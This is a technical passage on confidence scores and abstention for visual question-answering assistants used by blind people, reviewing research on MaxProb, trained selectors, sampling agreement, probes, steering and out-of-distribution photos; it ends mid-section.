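One weakness of MaxProb is that it treats synonyms in the answer list as separate answers. If "sofa" gets a probability of 0.48 and "couch" gets 0.47, MaxProb is only 0.48, although the model gives their shared meaning a probability of 0.95. Whitehead and colleagues show an example with synonymous answers in which the model's answer was correct but a system using MaxProb withheld it.

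MaxProb is also erratic at low risk. When Dancette and colleagues trained OFA-Base on more data, its accuracy rose only from 74.9% to 75.2%, but its C@1% rose from 3.5% to 14.9%. For OFA-Large, the same extra data lowered C@1% from 20.6% to 16.3%. A few errors among the most confident answers are enough to cause such swings. A developer who relies on MaxProb therefore can't assume that a retrained model will safely answer as many questions as the old one did.

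Vector scaling corrects the raw scores before the softmax. Each answer has its own weight w and offset b, which change its score from z to wz + b. The developer fits them on questions the model did not train on. If a model is too confident whenever it answers "white", the correction can lower the score for "white" without changing the score for "blue". For CLIP-ViL, vector scaling raised C@1% from 6.8% to 12.4%. It can also change which answer scores highest, but this barely affected accuracy.

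A simpler correction, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by the same number. Whitehead and colleagues left it out, reasoning that it does not change the ranking of questions. That is always true with two possible answers, but with more, the ranking can change. Suppose that on photo A the top answer has one rival, 1 point behind, and on photo B it has ten rivals, each 3 points behind. MaxProb is 0.73 for A and 0.67 for B. Doubling all the raw scores raises it to 0.88 for A and 0.98 for B, which reverses their order. Temperature scaling may well do little in practice, but it takes so little computation that it is worth testing.

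### The Selector

Whitehead and colleagues got better results from a small separate network called the Selector. It predicts how accurate an answer will be from four inputs taken from inside the answering model: the model's representation of the question, its representation of the image in light of the question, a representation that combines the two, and the answer probabilities. They trained the Selector on about 86,000 questions that the answering model had not trained on. People had already answered these questions, so the researchers could calculate the accuracy of each of the model's answers and use it as the target.

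| C@1% | MaxProb | Vector scaling | Selector | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 5.8% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 60.3% |
| ViLBERT | 7.5% | 8.8% | 11.3% | 63.0% |
| VisualBERT | 6.9% | 9.7% | 10.7% | 64.0% |
| CLIP-ViL | 6.8% | 12.4% | 15.7% | 65.7% |

The Selector was best for all four models. Vector scaling achieved nearly two-thirds of the Selector's gain on CLIP-ViL and three-quarters on VisualBERT, but only about 15% on Pythia. Even with the Selector, every model was about 50 percentage points short of perfect selection.

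Whitehead and colleagues trained versions of the Selector with some inputs removed to find out which ones mattered. On their validation questions, the Selector reached a C@1% of 0.00% with only the image and 0.02% with only the question. A question-only Selector gives "How many milligrams?" the same score whether the photo is sharp or blurred. It can learn that some types of question are easier than others, which was enough to cover 76% of questions at 20% risk, but it can't pick out a group of answers of which 99% are right. The combined representation of image and question reached a C@1% of 13.3% on its own, about the same as all four inputs together (12.9%), although the full set did better at 5% risk.

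The Selector's training target also affected C@1%. Training it to classify each answer as correct or incorrect gave only 6.5%, roughly the same as MaxProb, while training it to predict accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 (regression) gave the 12.9%. Whitehead and colleagues suggest that regression teaches the Selector to rank an answer that most people gave above one that only a few gave. If so, the advantage depends on partial credit, and a service that scores doses as either right or wrong would probably not get the same gain.

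### Learning from Your Peers

The Selector must be trained on questions that the answering model has not trained on, because a model does unusually well on its own training data. Dancette and colleagues report that CLIP-ViL scored 87% on its training questions and 71% on new ones. A Selector trained on the answering model's training questions gets few examples of mistakes and learns to accept nearly every answer. But holding questions back leaves less training data for both networks.

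Their method, Learning from Your Peers, avoids this trade-off in five steps:

1. Split the training data into N parts (they used ten) that have no images in common.
2. For each part, train a model on all the other parts.
3. Have that model answer the questions in the part it has not seen, and record how accurate each answer is.
4. Train the final answering model on all the data.
5. Train the Selector on all the data too, with the recorded accuracies as its targets.

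The targets therefore record the "peer" models' mistakes, not the final model's. The reasoning is that if a peer model failed on a question it had not seen, the final model would probably fail on similar questions, even if it has memorised the answer to that one.

| C@1% | Selector trained on held-out data | Selector trained on the model's own data | Learning from Your Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | 15.8% | 6.5% | 18.4% |
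| OFA-Base | 23.8% | 26.6% | 27.7% |
| OFA-Large | 30.9% | 31.5% | 32.9% |

CLIP-ViL overfit enough that, without the peers, its Selector was hardly better than MaxProb. The OFA models overfit less, so they gained from the extra data even without the peers.

According to the paper's summary, C@1% reached 32.92%, double the previous best of 15.79%. Both figures are correct, but they come from different answering models: the first from OFA-Large and the second from CLIP-ViL. OFA-Large already reached 30.86% with the older way of training the Selector, so about 15 of the 17 percentage points come from the better answering model and about two from the new method. Part of that two-point gain comes from the additional data, since OFA-Large reached 31.47% when both networks were simply trained on all of it.

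A gain of two points is still worth having if it takes little extra computation. The method needs N extra training runs but adds no work when a user asks a question, because the peers are used only during training. For OFA-Base, two parts worked almost as well as ten (27.6% against 27.7%). The size of the Selector's training set mattered more, with C@1% falling to 22.6% when only 5% of the data was used.

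### How likely the model found its own answer

For a vision-language model, the developer's choice of confidence score depends largely on how much of the model they can see.

| Signal | Access required | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | Token probabilities | None |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few words, or one short call |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short call |
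| Agreement across ten samples | Text only | Nine more answers |
| Agreement across rephrased questions | Text only, plus a question generator | Up to five more answers |
| Probe of the model's internal state | Internals and labelled questions | Very little |
| Feature steering | Internals and a sparse autoencoder | About 1% more time |

Answer likelihood is the closest equivalent to MaxProb. A vision-language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The likelihood of an answer y with L tokens, given the photo and question x, is the product

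$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(y_l\mid y_{1},\dots,y_{l-1},x)$$

Scoring an answer by the product of its token probabilities penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a three-token answer scores 0.86 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.36. Developers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean, which gives 0.95 in both cases. But the mean can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If a sentence about a pill bottle has ten tokens at 0.99 and one digit of the dose at 0.5, its mean is 0.93. An assistant that answers in full sentences would do better to score the dose separately.

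In some models the likelihood is almost constant. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had an average confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 questions from VQA v2 but got only 55.6% of them right. Every answer scored at least 0.9, so a system that abstained below 0.9 would still have answered every question. The paper suggests that the model's instruction training may partly explain this. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on medical images, cites earlier findings that token probabilities become less reliable after developers train a model on human preferences, as they do with most assistants.

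Likelihood is also a poor guide to correctness when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, describe a measurement question whose correct answer was 2 inches. The model answered 3, and its confidence in that answer rose sharply as its reasoning converged on it. By the time the model writes "3", its own text has made that token easy to predict, so the likelihood mainly shows that the answer agrees with the reasoning, which may rest on a misreading of the picture.

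They tested this explanation on 3,900 questions where the final answer also appeared in the reasoning. They measured how well the likelihood ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random order. The score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. When they masked every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recalculated the likelihood of the same answers, the score rose to 0.48. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is good evidence that the mentions caused much of the drop, at least on this set of questions.

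### Asking the model

A developer can also ask the model to rate its confidence, for instance from 0 to 100. This works with any assistant, but models tend to give high numbers. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all the confidence ratings from five open models were above 80%, whether the answers were right or wrong.

Models also tend to use only a few different numbers to state their confidence, which makes it hard to set a fine threshold. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes averaging the numbers a model might write, weighted by the probabilities of their digits. Suppose a model writes "95" but had a 40% chance of writing "85". The weighted average is 91, which distinguishes this answer from one where "95" was nearly certain. In tests on text, this method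 did about as well as asking for the confidence repeatedly, with less computation. However, it needs token probabilities, so a developer who has only the model's text can't use it.

It is not clear what a model's stated confidence is based on. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) asked a Qwen3-VL model for two scores, one for its reading of the image and one for its reasoning, and varied the text that came before them. In about 64% to 73% of cases, the probabilities the model gave to the possible image scores barely changed. After training meant to improve its stated confidence, the range was 70% to 79%. The image score can still be useful, because a photo is equally blurred whatever the model writes about it, but developers shouldn't treat it as a measure of the reasoning.

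*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the stated confidence of several families of language models using the Brier score, which is usually the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always score better than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Under the usual definition, a model that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.25.

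These scores partly reflect accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% confidence to every answer scores 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Large models may therefore score better partly because they answer more questions correctly. Companies have released newer models since that comparison.

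P(True) is a different way of asking. The developer shows the model the photo, the question and its own answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and calculates

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

from the probabilities of the next token. The result is a continuous score. It also avoids some of the damage from reasoning, because the model judges the answer in a separate step, but the same model that misread the label is marking its own work.

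### Agreement between several answers

When sighted workers read one user's oven as 425, 400 and 450, their disagreement was a warning that an answer might be wrong. A developer can get a similar warning from a single model by asking it the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses the words of its answer. The confidence score is the share of answers that match the most common one, so seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. This method requires no access to the model's internals.

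Welch and colleagues tested agreement across ten answers against the other signals, using versions of Qwen3-VL-8B that answered directly, reasoned when prompted, or had been trained to reason. In the table, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random, as before.

| Questions and signal | Answers directly | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with images: likelihood | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
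| Maths with images: P(True) | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Maths with images: agreement | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Outside knowledge: likelihood | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Outside knowledge: P(True) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Outside knowledge: agreement | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Pet breeds: likelihood | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Pet breeds: P(True) | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Pet breeds: agreement | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

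On the maths questions, training the model to reason raised its accuracy from 64% to 80% but left its likelihood almost useless for deciding when to abstain. Agreement became more useful for that decision, both on the maths questions and on a fourth set of college-level questions. Welch and colleagues conclude that agreement is a practical choice for models that reason, and the maths results strongly support this conclusion.

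Recognising a pet's breed from a photo is mostly a matter of looking, and reasoning did not make the model more accurate at it. On the pet photos, agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.22, and P(True) did much better with the model trained to reason. Many questions from blind users, such as the colour of a shirt or the contents of a can, resemble the pet task more than the maths task. For these, a developer might get a better score at a tenth of the cost by having the model answer directly and using the likelihood.

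Unlike those photos, the ones in the VizWiz collection were taken by blind people. In *Selectively Answering Visual Questions*, Eisenschlos, Maina and colleagues (2024) used about 4,000 VizWiz questions and sampled ten model answers to each. Free-text answers rarely match exactly, and even "system restore" and "a system restore" count as different. They therefore proposed Avg BLEU, which compares every pair of distinct answers for shared wording and gives more weight to likelier answers. The table shows how many answers from LLaVA 13B, an open model of the time, each signal could let through if 80% of those let through had to be correct.

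| Signal | Share of the model's attempted answers | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct answers | 8.7% | 3% |
| Likelihood | 20.8% | 7% |
| Most common answer | 28.4% | 10% |
| Avg BLEU | 33.3% | 11% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. LLaVA attempted only 34% of the questions and called the rest unanswerable, so even with the best signal, the system could answer only one question in nine. The accuracy measure was also lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it matched any one of up to ten people's answers. With another model, Flamingo, likelihood did better than Avg BLEU when 60% or 70% of the answers had to be correct.

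Comparing answers by their wording is especially risky for medicines. "Apply twice a day" and "apply four times a day" share most of their words, so a measure of word overlap may treat them as nearly agreeing. A service should extract the number from each answer and require an exact match.

Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, estimate whether a model's answer is right by varying the question. Their method gives the photo and the model's first answer to a small question generator, which writes questions that would have that answer. It then puts up to five of these questions to the original model and counts how often the answer stays the same. The generated questions are not always good paraphrases. For the answer "water", one of them was "what is the water called?", which already contains the answer.

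On questions that need outside knowledge, a system using the model's confidence alone could answer 25% at 20% risk. When Khan and Fu kept only the answers that stayed the same across all five rephrasings, coverage at that risk was 44% of the remaining answers. Those were only about 40% of the total, so the system would answer about 18% of all questions, down from 25%. Consistency still contains information that confidence lacks, since some very confident wrong answers failed the consistency check. A developer should therefore combine the two in one score instead of requiring five matching answers.

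Errors that the model repeats every time are a more basic problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), a study of language models, calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all give the same wrong answer as the model's first choice. No agreement threshold can catch such an error. Such errors seem likely with photos, because sampling varies the model's words but not the photo. If glare makes a 3 look like an 8, the model may read 8 every time. It may also take the date "10/01" to mean October 1st every time.

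Such errors also limit how low the risk can go. With ten samples, the highest possible score is ten out of ten, and the system can't use the score to rank the answers that reach it. If 3% of those answers are wrong, no threshold on agreement alone will bring the risk down to 1%. The developer then needs a second signal to separate the wrong answers from the right ones, or a new photo from a different angle.

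Measuring agreement across ten samples also takes about ten times the computation of a single answer, and reasoning makes each sample longer. The service can generate the samples at the same time, so the user need not wait ten times as long. It could also reserve repeated sampling for questions about medicines, money and dates.

### Reading the model's internal state

Vision-language models sometimes answer without using the image. Asked the colour of a banana in a completely dark photo, a model might well answer "yellow", and could do so with high confidence every time it is sampled. Khanmohammadi and colleagues designed a confidence score for this problem. Their method builds on the Selector and uses a small network, called a probe, that takes the answering model's internal state as input and predicts whether the answer will be right.

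The BICR method runs each training question through the model twice, once with the real image and once with a black one. A probe learns to predict whether the answer is correct from the model's internal state in the first run. If the answer was correct, training also penalises the probe unless its confidence is higher with the real image than with the black one by a set margin. In use, the model runs only once, with the real image. The probe reads the internal state before the model starts to write, so an assistant could ask for a better photo straight away.

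BICR was compared with seven other methods on five open models and about 30,500 test questions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Signal | AUROC (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
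|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 55.7% | 38.0% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 60.0% | 18.5% |
| Stated confidence | 65.6% | 27.5% |
| Probe without black images | 76.6% | 9.3% |
| BICR | 78.6% | 7.1% |

A probe that reads the model's internal state did much better than asking the model, and adding the black images improved the probe by only about two points. But CCPS, another method that uses the internal state, averaged 63.1%, below stated confidence. It measures how stable that state is. Paraphrasing the prompt scored between 73.5% on one model and 43.4% on another, where a wrong answer was more likely than a right one to get the higher score.

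Even BICR is far from meeting a 1% risk limit. Among the answers to which it gave at least 80% confidence, about 9% were wrong. The test also included no photos taken by blind people, and 70% of it came from two sets of fairly simple questions about everyday images. A black image is an extreme case, so a probe that has learned to detect a missing picture may be worse at detecting that a thumb covers half of the label.

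P(True) did hardly better than chance here but was one of the better signals in several of Welch and colleagues' tests, which used different models, questions and prompts. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of measurement can also change which signal looks better, even for the same answers. It notes that some earlier studies favoured stated confidence, while others favoured token probabilities or agreement. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) adds that researchers have hardly explored methods designed specifically for images. For now, published rankings are a weak guide to what will work in a particular assistant.

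Access to the model may determine which method a developer can use. A company that runs its own model can train a probe on its users' photos if they consent and sighted people label the answers. A small developer who rents a closed model can't do this and may have only stated confidence and agreement. In that case, I expect agreement to be the safer basis for deciding whether to abstain on a question about a dose, because stated confidence is often high for wrong answers.

 

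### Steering the model towards abstention

The methods so far score an answer and use a threshold to decide whether to abstain. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) instead change the model's internal state to make it more likely to abstain. They do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal state as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

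Dr. No finds the useful features using 5,000 answerable multiple-choice questions and 20,000 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions were made by swapping the photo, asking about absent objects, adding false premises or removing the right option. Among the cases that the model handled correctly, Dr. No identifies features that were more active when the model abstained and others that were more active when it answered. While the model reads a new question, Dr. No strengthens the top three abstention features and weakens the top three answering features. It makes larger changes when the abstention features are already active, to avoid suppressing answers to easy questions.

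On UNK-VQA, a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, the results for the LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B model were:

| Method | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Prompt telling the model to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
| P(True) with a threshold | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Steering without the autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2% |
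| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |

The harmonic mean is low if either of the other two figures is low, which is why the prompt does so badly. Dr. No has the best balance, but it leads P(True) by only 1.4 points, and most of its lead remains if the developer steers without the autoencoder. It adds only about 1% to the running time and half a gigabyte of memory.

Dr. No's success depended on why a question was unanswerable. When the question did not fit the image, Dr. No handled 57.6% of paired questions correctly, answering the normal version and abstaining on the altered one. The best threshold method handled 54.9% correctly. When the right option was missing from the list, Dr. No handled only 30.2% correctly, compared with 41.3% for a threshold on likelihood. Hasanov and colleagues also had to choose a different layer and steering strength for each of the two benchmarks, so a service would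 need to tune the method on its own questions.

All the visual tests were multiple-choice with an option to abstain, which a blind user's spoken question does not include. The published measures count correct answers and correct abstentions, so they do not show how often steering stops the model from misreading a label that a sighted person could read.

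## Photos and questions unlike the training data

A threshold keeps its error rate only while new questions resemble the ones the developer used to set it. Most of the results so far come from VQA v2, whose photos come from COCO, a large collection of everyday pictures. Sighted people took most of these photos, and the question writers could see them. Researchers call a photo or question out-of-distribution if it is unlike those used to train and tune the system. Many inputs from blind users are out-of-distribution for a system built on VQA v2.

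### What blind users photograph and ask

Someone who can't see the viewfinder may cut off half of a label, hold the phone too close to focus, or photograph a packet sideways. Users also ask about what they need to know, which may not be in the picture. A blind cook might ask aloud for the cooking time when the photo shows only the front of the box. The people who wrote the questions in VQA v2 could see the photos and would be unlikely to ask this, so the dataset contains few examples like it for a model to learn from.

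Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, cite an earlier analysis in which only 46% of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packaging were legible. They also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision Americans who regularly used AI to describe images. Two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part. Most needed two or three photos to get the information they wanted.

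Many respondents nevertheless relied on the AI's answers. Thirty-nine of the 86 (45%) said they always or mostly used AI alone to read a medication label, although several of the tools warn against this. More than half rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person. One respondent's assistant had mistaken canned pears for canned peaches, to which her husband is very allergic.

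### Clean and flawed photos of products

Garg and colleagues measured how much the flaws matter using 1,859 VizWiz photos of household products. Crowdworkers had already marked each photo for blur, bad framing, rotation and other problems. The researchers recorded the product, brand and variety in each photo, had four models describe the photo, and checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand. A description counted as correct only if it got all three details right, so "Diet Coke" was wrong for a can of Coke Zero.

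| Model | Clean photos (729) | Flawed photos (1,130) | Photos with several flaws (670 of the 1,130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Blind people took the clean photos too, and GPT-4.1 identified almost every product in them, so its errors on the flawed photos are unlikely to come from a lack of knowledge about American groceries. GPT-4.1 was right on 89% of photos whose only flaw was rotation, 84% of those with only bad framing and 78% of those with only blur. It was right on 57% of photos that were both blurred and rotated.

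A small change in a photo can determine whether a model identifies the object. All four models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in a blurred, sideways photo that cut off half of the letter M. Three of the four identified it in another photo that was also blurred and sideways but showed the whole M.

The wrong descriptions were often specific and plausible. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as Dole sliced strawberries in syrup and said the label had a picture of strawberries. A photo of a box of Sprite Zero did not show the word "Sprite", and GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero while the other three models called it Pepsi. Agreement among those three would have looked like good evidence to a user who compared applications.

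These figures probably overstate how well the models would have done in daily use. Garg and colleagues left out photos that most crowdworkers could not describe and products that the researchers themselves could not identify, so somebody could read every photo in the test. The researchers also could not reliably record expiry dates or ingredient lists, which users want and which are in smaller print. However, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may handle blur better.

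The test also does not show how many of the errors an assistant could have caught, because the prompt told the models to avoid vague language and the researchers did not collect confidence scores. If the wrong answers had low scores, a selective model could have withheld them and still identified most of the products.

### The mixture experiment

Dancette and colleagues had examined this question in 2023 with the models of the time. They tested selective models on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions, on the reasoning that a real service receives both. If u is the share of unfamiliar questions, the test questions come from the distribution

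$$P_{\text{test}}=(1-u)\,P_{\text{familiar}}+u\,P_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

The familiar questions came from VQA v2 and the unfamiliar ones from AdVQA, for which other researchers had asked people to write questions that models trained on VQA v2 would get wrong. One AdVQA question is "Which one of the following is NOT pictured here: sled, cat or bear?" The model OFA-Large answered "bear", but the correct answer was "cat". For another question, about what colour the traffic light will be when the vehicle may proceed, OFA-Large answered "red", presumably because the light in the photo was red.

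AdVQA's photos come from COCO, like those in VQA v2, so only the questions are unfamiliar. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about blur or bad framing. It shows how a system responds to questions that it often gets wrong and that its developers did not plan for.

Dancette and colleagues removed AdVQA questions whose photos were in the training data, which left 5,008. They mixed these with 45,000 ordinary questions, so that 10% of the questions were unfamiliar, then used fewer ordinary questions to raise that share to a third, a half and two-thirds. In the main experiments, they trained the system without any AdVQA questions and set its thresholds on VQA v2 alone.

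Even the mildest mixture made MaxProb, which uses the model's own probability as the confidence score, almost useless. The table gives OFA-Large's coverage at 1% risk.

| Confidence score | VQA v2 only | 10% AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 16.31% | 1.30% |
| Selector trained on held-out data | 30.86% | 23.53% |
| Selector trained by Learning from Your Peers | 32.92% | 25.38% |

The MaxProb row in the table uses the version of OFA-Large trained on all the data. With MaxProb, the version paired with the held-out Selector could answer 4.76% of questions. On that version, the Selector could answer about five times as many questions as MaxProb, rather than the eighteen times shown in the table.

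The model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 74.8%, a drop that would not alarm a developer who looked only at accuracy. These two figures imply that its accuracy on AdVQA alone was about 48%. The model must have given some wrong answers very high probabilities, because raising the threshold did not remove them until the system was answering almost no questions.

Larger shares of AdVQA questions defeated the trained Selectors too. With half of the questions from AdVQA, OFA-Base with a held-out Selector could answer 2.68% of the questions at 1% risk, compared with 23.8% on VQA v2 alone. (The *Appendix to Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, by Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues, also lists 3.21% for the same set-up. Either way, the system declined about 97% of the questions.)

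### Why a threshold set on familiar questions fails

A live service has to fix its threshold beforehand, so unfamiliar questions can raise its risk without any warning.

Suppose the system answers a share C_f of the familiar questions with risk R_f, and a share C_u of the unfamiliar ones with risk R_u. Its overall risk is

$$R=\frac{(1-u)\,C_f R_f+u\,C_u R_u}{(1-u)\,C_f+u\,C_u}$$

A developer who sets the threshold on familiar questions controls only R_f, the risk on those questions. The overall risk stays on target if the system declines to answer nearly all unfamiliar questions, or if its answers to them are about as reliable as its other answers.

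The target risk for OFA-Large with Learning from Your Peers was 1%. On VQA v2, the system answered 32.8% of the questions at 0.99% risk. When AdVQA questions made up 10% of the mixture, it answered 30.2% at 1.47% risk. From these figures, the formula gives a C_u of roughly 7% and an R_u of roughly 23%. These estimates are rough because the ordinary questions in the mixture were only a sample of the VQA v2 test set. They indicate that the Selector flagged most AdVQA questions as risky, so the system answered them about a fifth as often as ordinary ones, but its error rate on those it did answer was over 20 times the target.

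At the same rates, a half-and-half mixture would have a risk of nearly 5%. A user would have no sign of the change, since the assistant would sound the same and even abstain more often.

MaxProb's risk at its preset threshold was similar, 1.57% in the 10% mixture. But getting back to the 1% target reduced coverage from 14% to 1.3% with MaxProb, compared with 30% to 25% with Learning from Your Peers.

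Effective reliability with a penalty of 100 shows how much such errors would hurt a service that can't tolerate them. The scores are again multiplied by 100, and both models in the table use Learning from Your Peers.

| Share from AdVQA | OFA-Large, C@1% | OFA-Large, effective reliability | CLIP-ViL, C@1% | CLIP-ViL, effective reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 18.8 | 18.4% | 9.7 |
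| 10% | 25.4% | 10.3 | 15.2% | 7.1 |
| A third | 9.4% | −12.9 | 7.1% | 3.4 |
| Half | 3.5% | −29.5 | 3.4% | −0.04 |
| Two-thirds | 0.1% | −44.5 | 2.1% | −0.9 |

When a third of the questions came from AdVQA, almost every system scored below zero and would have served its users better by answering no questions. Dancette and colleagues write that all of them scored below zero, but in their own results, CLIP-ViL with Learning from Your Peers scored 3.4.

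CLIP-ViL was the least accurate of the three models Dancette and colleagues tested, in every mixture. It held up better here because it answered fewer questions at a given target, and so gave fewer bad answers. They observe that the better a model does on familiar questions, the more its performance drops when the same threshold is used on unfamiliar ones. With only three models this is a weak generalisation, but it is a reason to test again and set a new threshold when a service upgrades to a more accurate model.

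For a system trained on sighted people's photos, it is quite realistic for a third of inputs to be unusual in some way, although most services will never receive a third of their questions from people trying to defeat the model. Of the product photos that Garg and colleagues kept, 61% had at least one flaw, but they chose the photos partly for their flaws, so the figure doesn't measure how common flaws are in general.

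### Two remedies that did not help

One remedy is to give the Selector a measure of how unusual a question is. Dancette and colleagues tried two such measures. The first scores a new input by its distance from the training examples whose internal representations are closest to its own. The second groups the training examples into clusters and measures the input's distance from them, adjusting for each cluster's spread.

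| Inputs to the Selector | C@1% | C@5% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.05% | 41.83% |
| With distance to nearest examples | 19.92% | 41.78% |
| With distance to clusters | 18.99% | 41.90% |

In these results for the 10% mixture, the largest gain is less than one percentage point, and it disappears at 5% risk. A likely reason is that AdVQA questions are not unusual in the way these scores measure. "Is this a dalmatian?" is an ordinary question about an ordinary photo, and it is hard because the dog looks like a dalmatian but isn't one. Distance scores might do better on blurred photos, where the image itself is unusual.

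The other remedy is to train the Selector on a different kind of unfamiliar data, in the hope of making it more cautious in general. Kamath, Jia and Liang found in 2020 that this helped systems that answer questions about text. Dancette and colleagues tried it with two collections: OK-VQA, which pairs familiar photos with questions that need outside knowledge, and VizWiz, whose photos and questions are both unfamiliar. Coverage at 1% risk fell slightly, from 19.0% to 18.5% in the 10% mixture and from 2.7% to 2.6% in the half-and-half one. With only OK-VQA, whose photos are more like AdVQA's, coverage was 18.4% in the 10% mixture and 1.7% in the half-and-half one.

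The OFA-Base results come from single runs, so differences this small could be chance and don't show that the extra data does harm. But training on examples of one kind of unfamiliar question gave no useful protection against another, so developers can't assume that training a model on blurred photos will make it more likely to abstain on trick questions.

More recent results are somewhat more encouraging for models trained to decline. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) describes models trained on a collection called KoNA to decline invalid requests, including the invalid parts of otherwise answerable requests. The researchers then tested them on 750 examples with photos from CC3M, a collection not used in training. The trained models still performed well, while the untrained ones had particular trouble with requests that mixed valid and invalid parts. However, the researchers generated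 the new questions by the same procedure as the old ones, so only the source of the photos changed, and the test did not use blind people's photos. It is almost the reverse of the AdVQA experiment, which kept the source of the photos and changed the questions.

### Adding photos taken by blind people

Another experiment in the appendix uses VizWiz for the unfamiliar part of the mixture. This setup is closer to how a visual assistant is used, and the results at first appear better.

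| Half VQA v2, half unfamiliar questions | Accuracy | C@1%, held-out Selector | C@1%, Learning from Your Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdVQA | 59% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| VizWiz | 48% | 9.3% | 11.8% |

OFA-Base was much less accurate on the mixture with VizWiz, but it could answer about three times as many questions at 1% risk. Dancette and colleagues say this is because VizWiz questions are very different from those in VQA v2, which makes the two easier for models to distinguish.

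The published figures for the half-and-half mixture do not separate VQA v2 questions from VizWiz questions, so they are compatible with a system that answers sighted people's questions and almost none of blind people's. OFA-Base with the held-out Selector could answer 23.8% of VQA v2 questions at 1% risk. If it had declined every VizWiz question and treated the others as usual, it would have covered 11.9% of the mixture, more than the 9.3% it achieved. Its accuracy on the VizWiz half, worked back from the averages, was only about 21%, so a cautious system would have had few correct answers to give blind users.

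A developer should therefore report coverage and risk separately for blind users' questions. With a much newer model, Rodriguez and Rohrbach obtained 8% coverage of VizWiz questions at 20% risk. This result looks worse, but it is more informative because it is for blind users' questions alone.

The experiment with 10% VizWiz questions is hard to interpret. The held-out Selector's coverage was 25.8%, higher than with no VizWiz questions. The row for Learning from Your Peers lists 36.5% coverage but also 76.1% accuracy, while the other rows list 69.0% accuracy and the same model scored only 75.2% on VQA v2 alone. Adding photos that the model usually gets wrong can't have made it more accurate, so that row probably comes from a different set of questions, and its coverage should not be compared with the others.

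### How confidence changes as the picture disappears

A mixture of collections changes many things at once. A more controlled approach is to make one photo gradually harder to see and check whether the confidence score falls along with the accuracy. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that raising the confidence threshold reduced errors on ordinary video questions, but that the model's confidence dropped too little when the evidence got worse.

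Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, measured the gap with simulated fog and murky water. They took 1,000 COCO photos, estimated the distance to everything in each one, and added fog according to a standard physical formula. If the visibility is V metres, the share of an object's light that reaches a camera z metres away is

$$t=e^{-3.912\,z/V}$$

The constant is 3.912 because visibility, V, is usually defined as the distance in metres at which t is 2%. For an object 10 metres away, 53% of the light gets through at a visibility of 62.5 metres, 8% at 15.6 metres and less than 1% at 7.8 metres.

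They drew a red box around one object after adding the fog, so that the box stayed visible, and asked five small open models to choose what was in it from four options. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. They recorded the probability of the chosen option and the confidence that the model stated. In separate runs they added a fifth option, worded either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know". The results for Qwen3-VL-2B in fog were:

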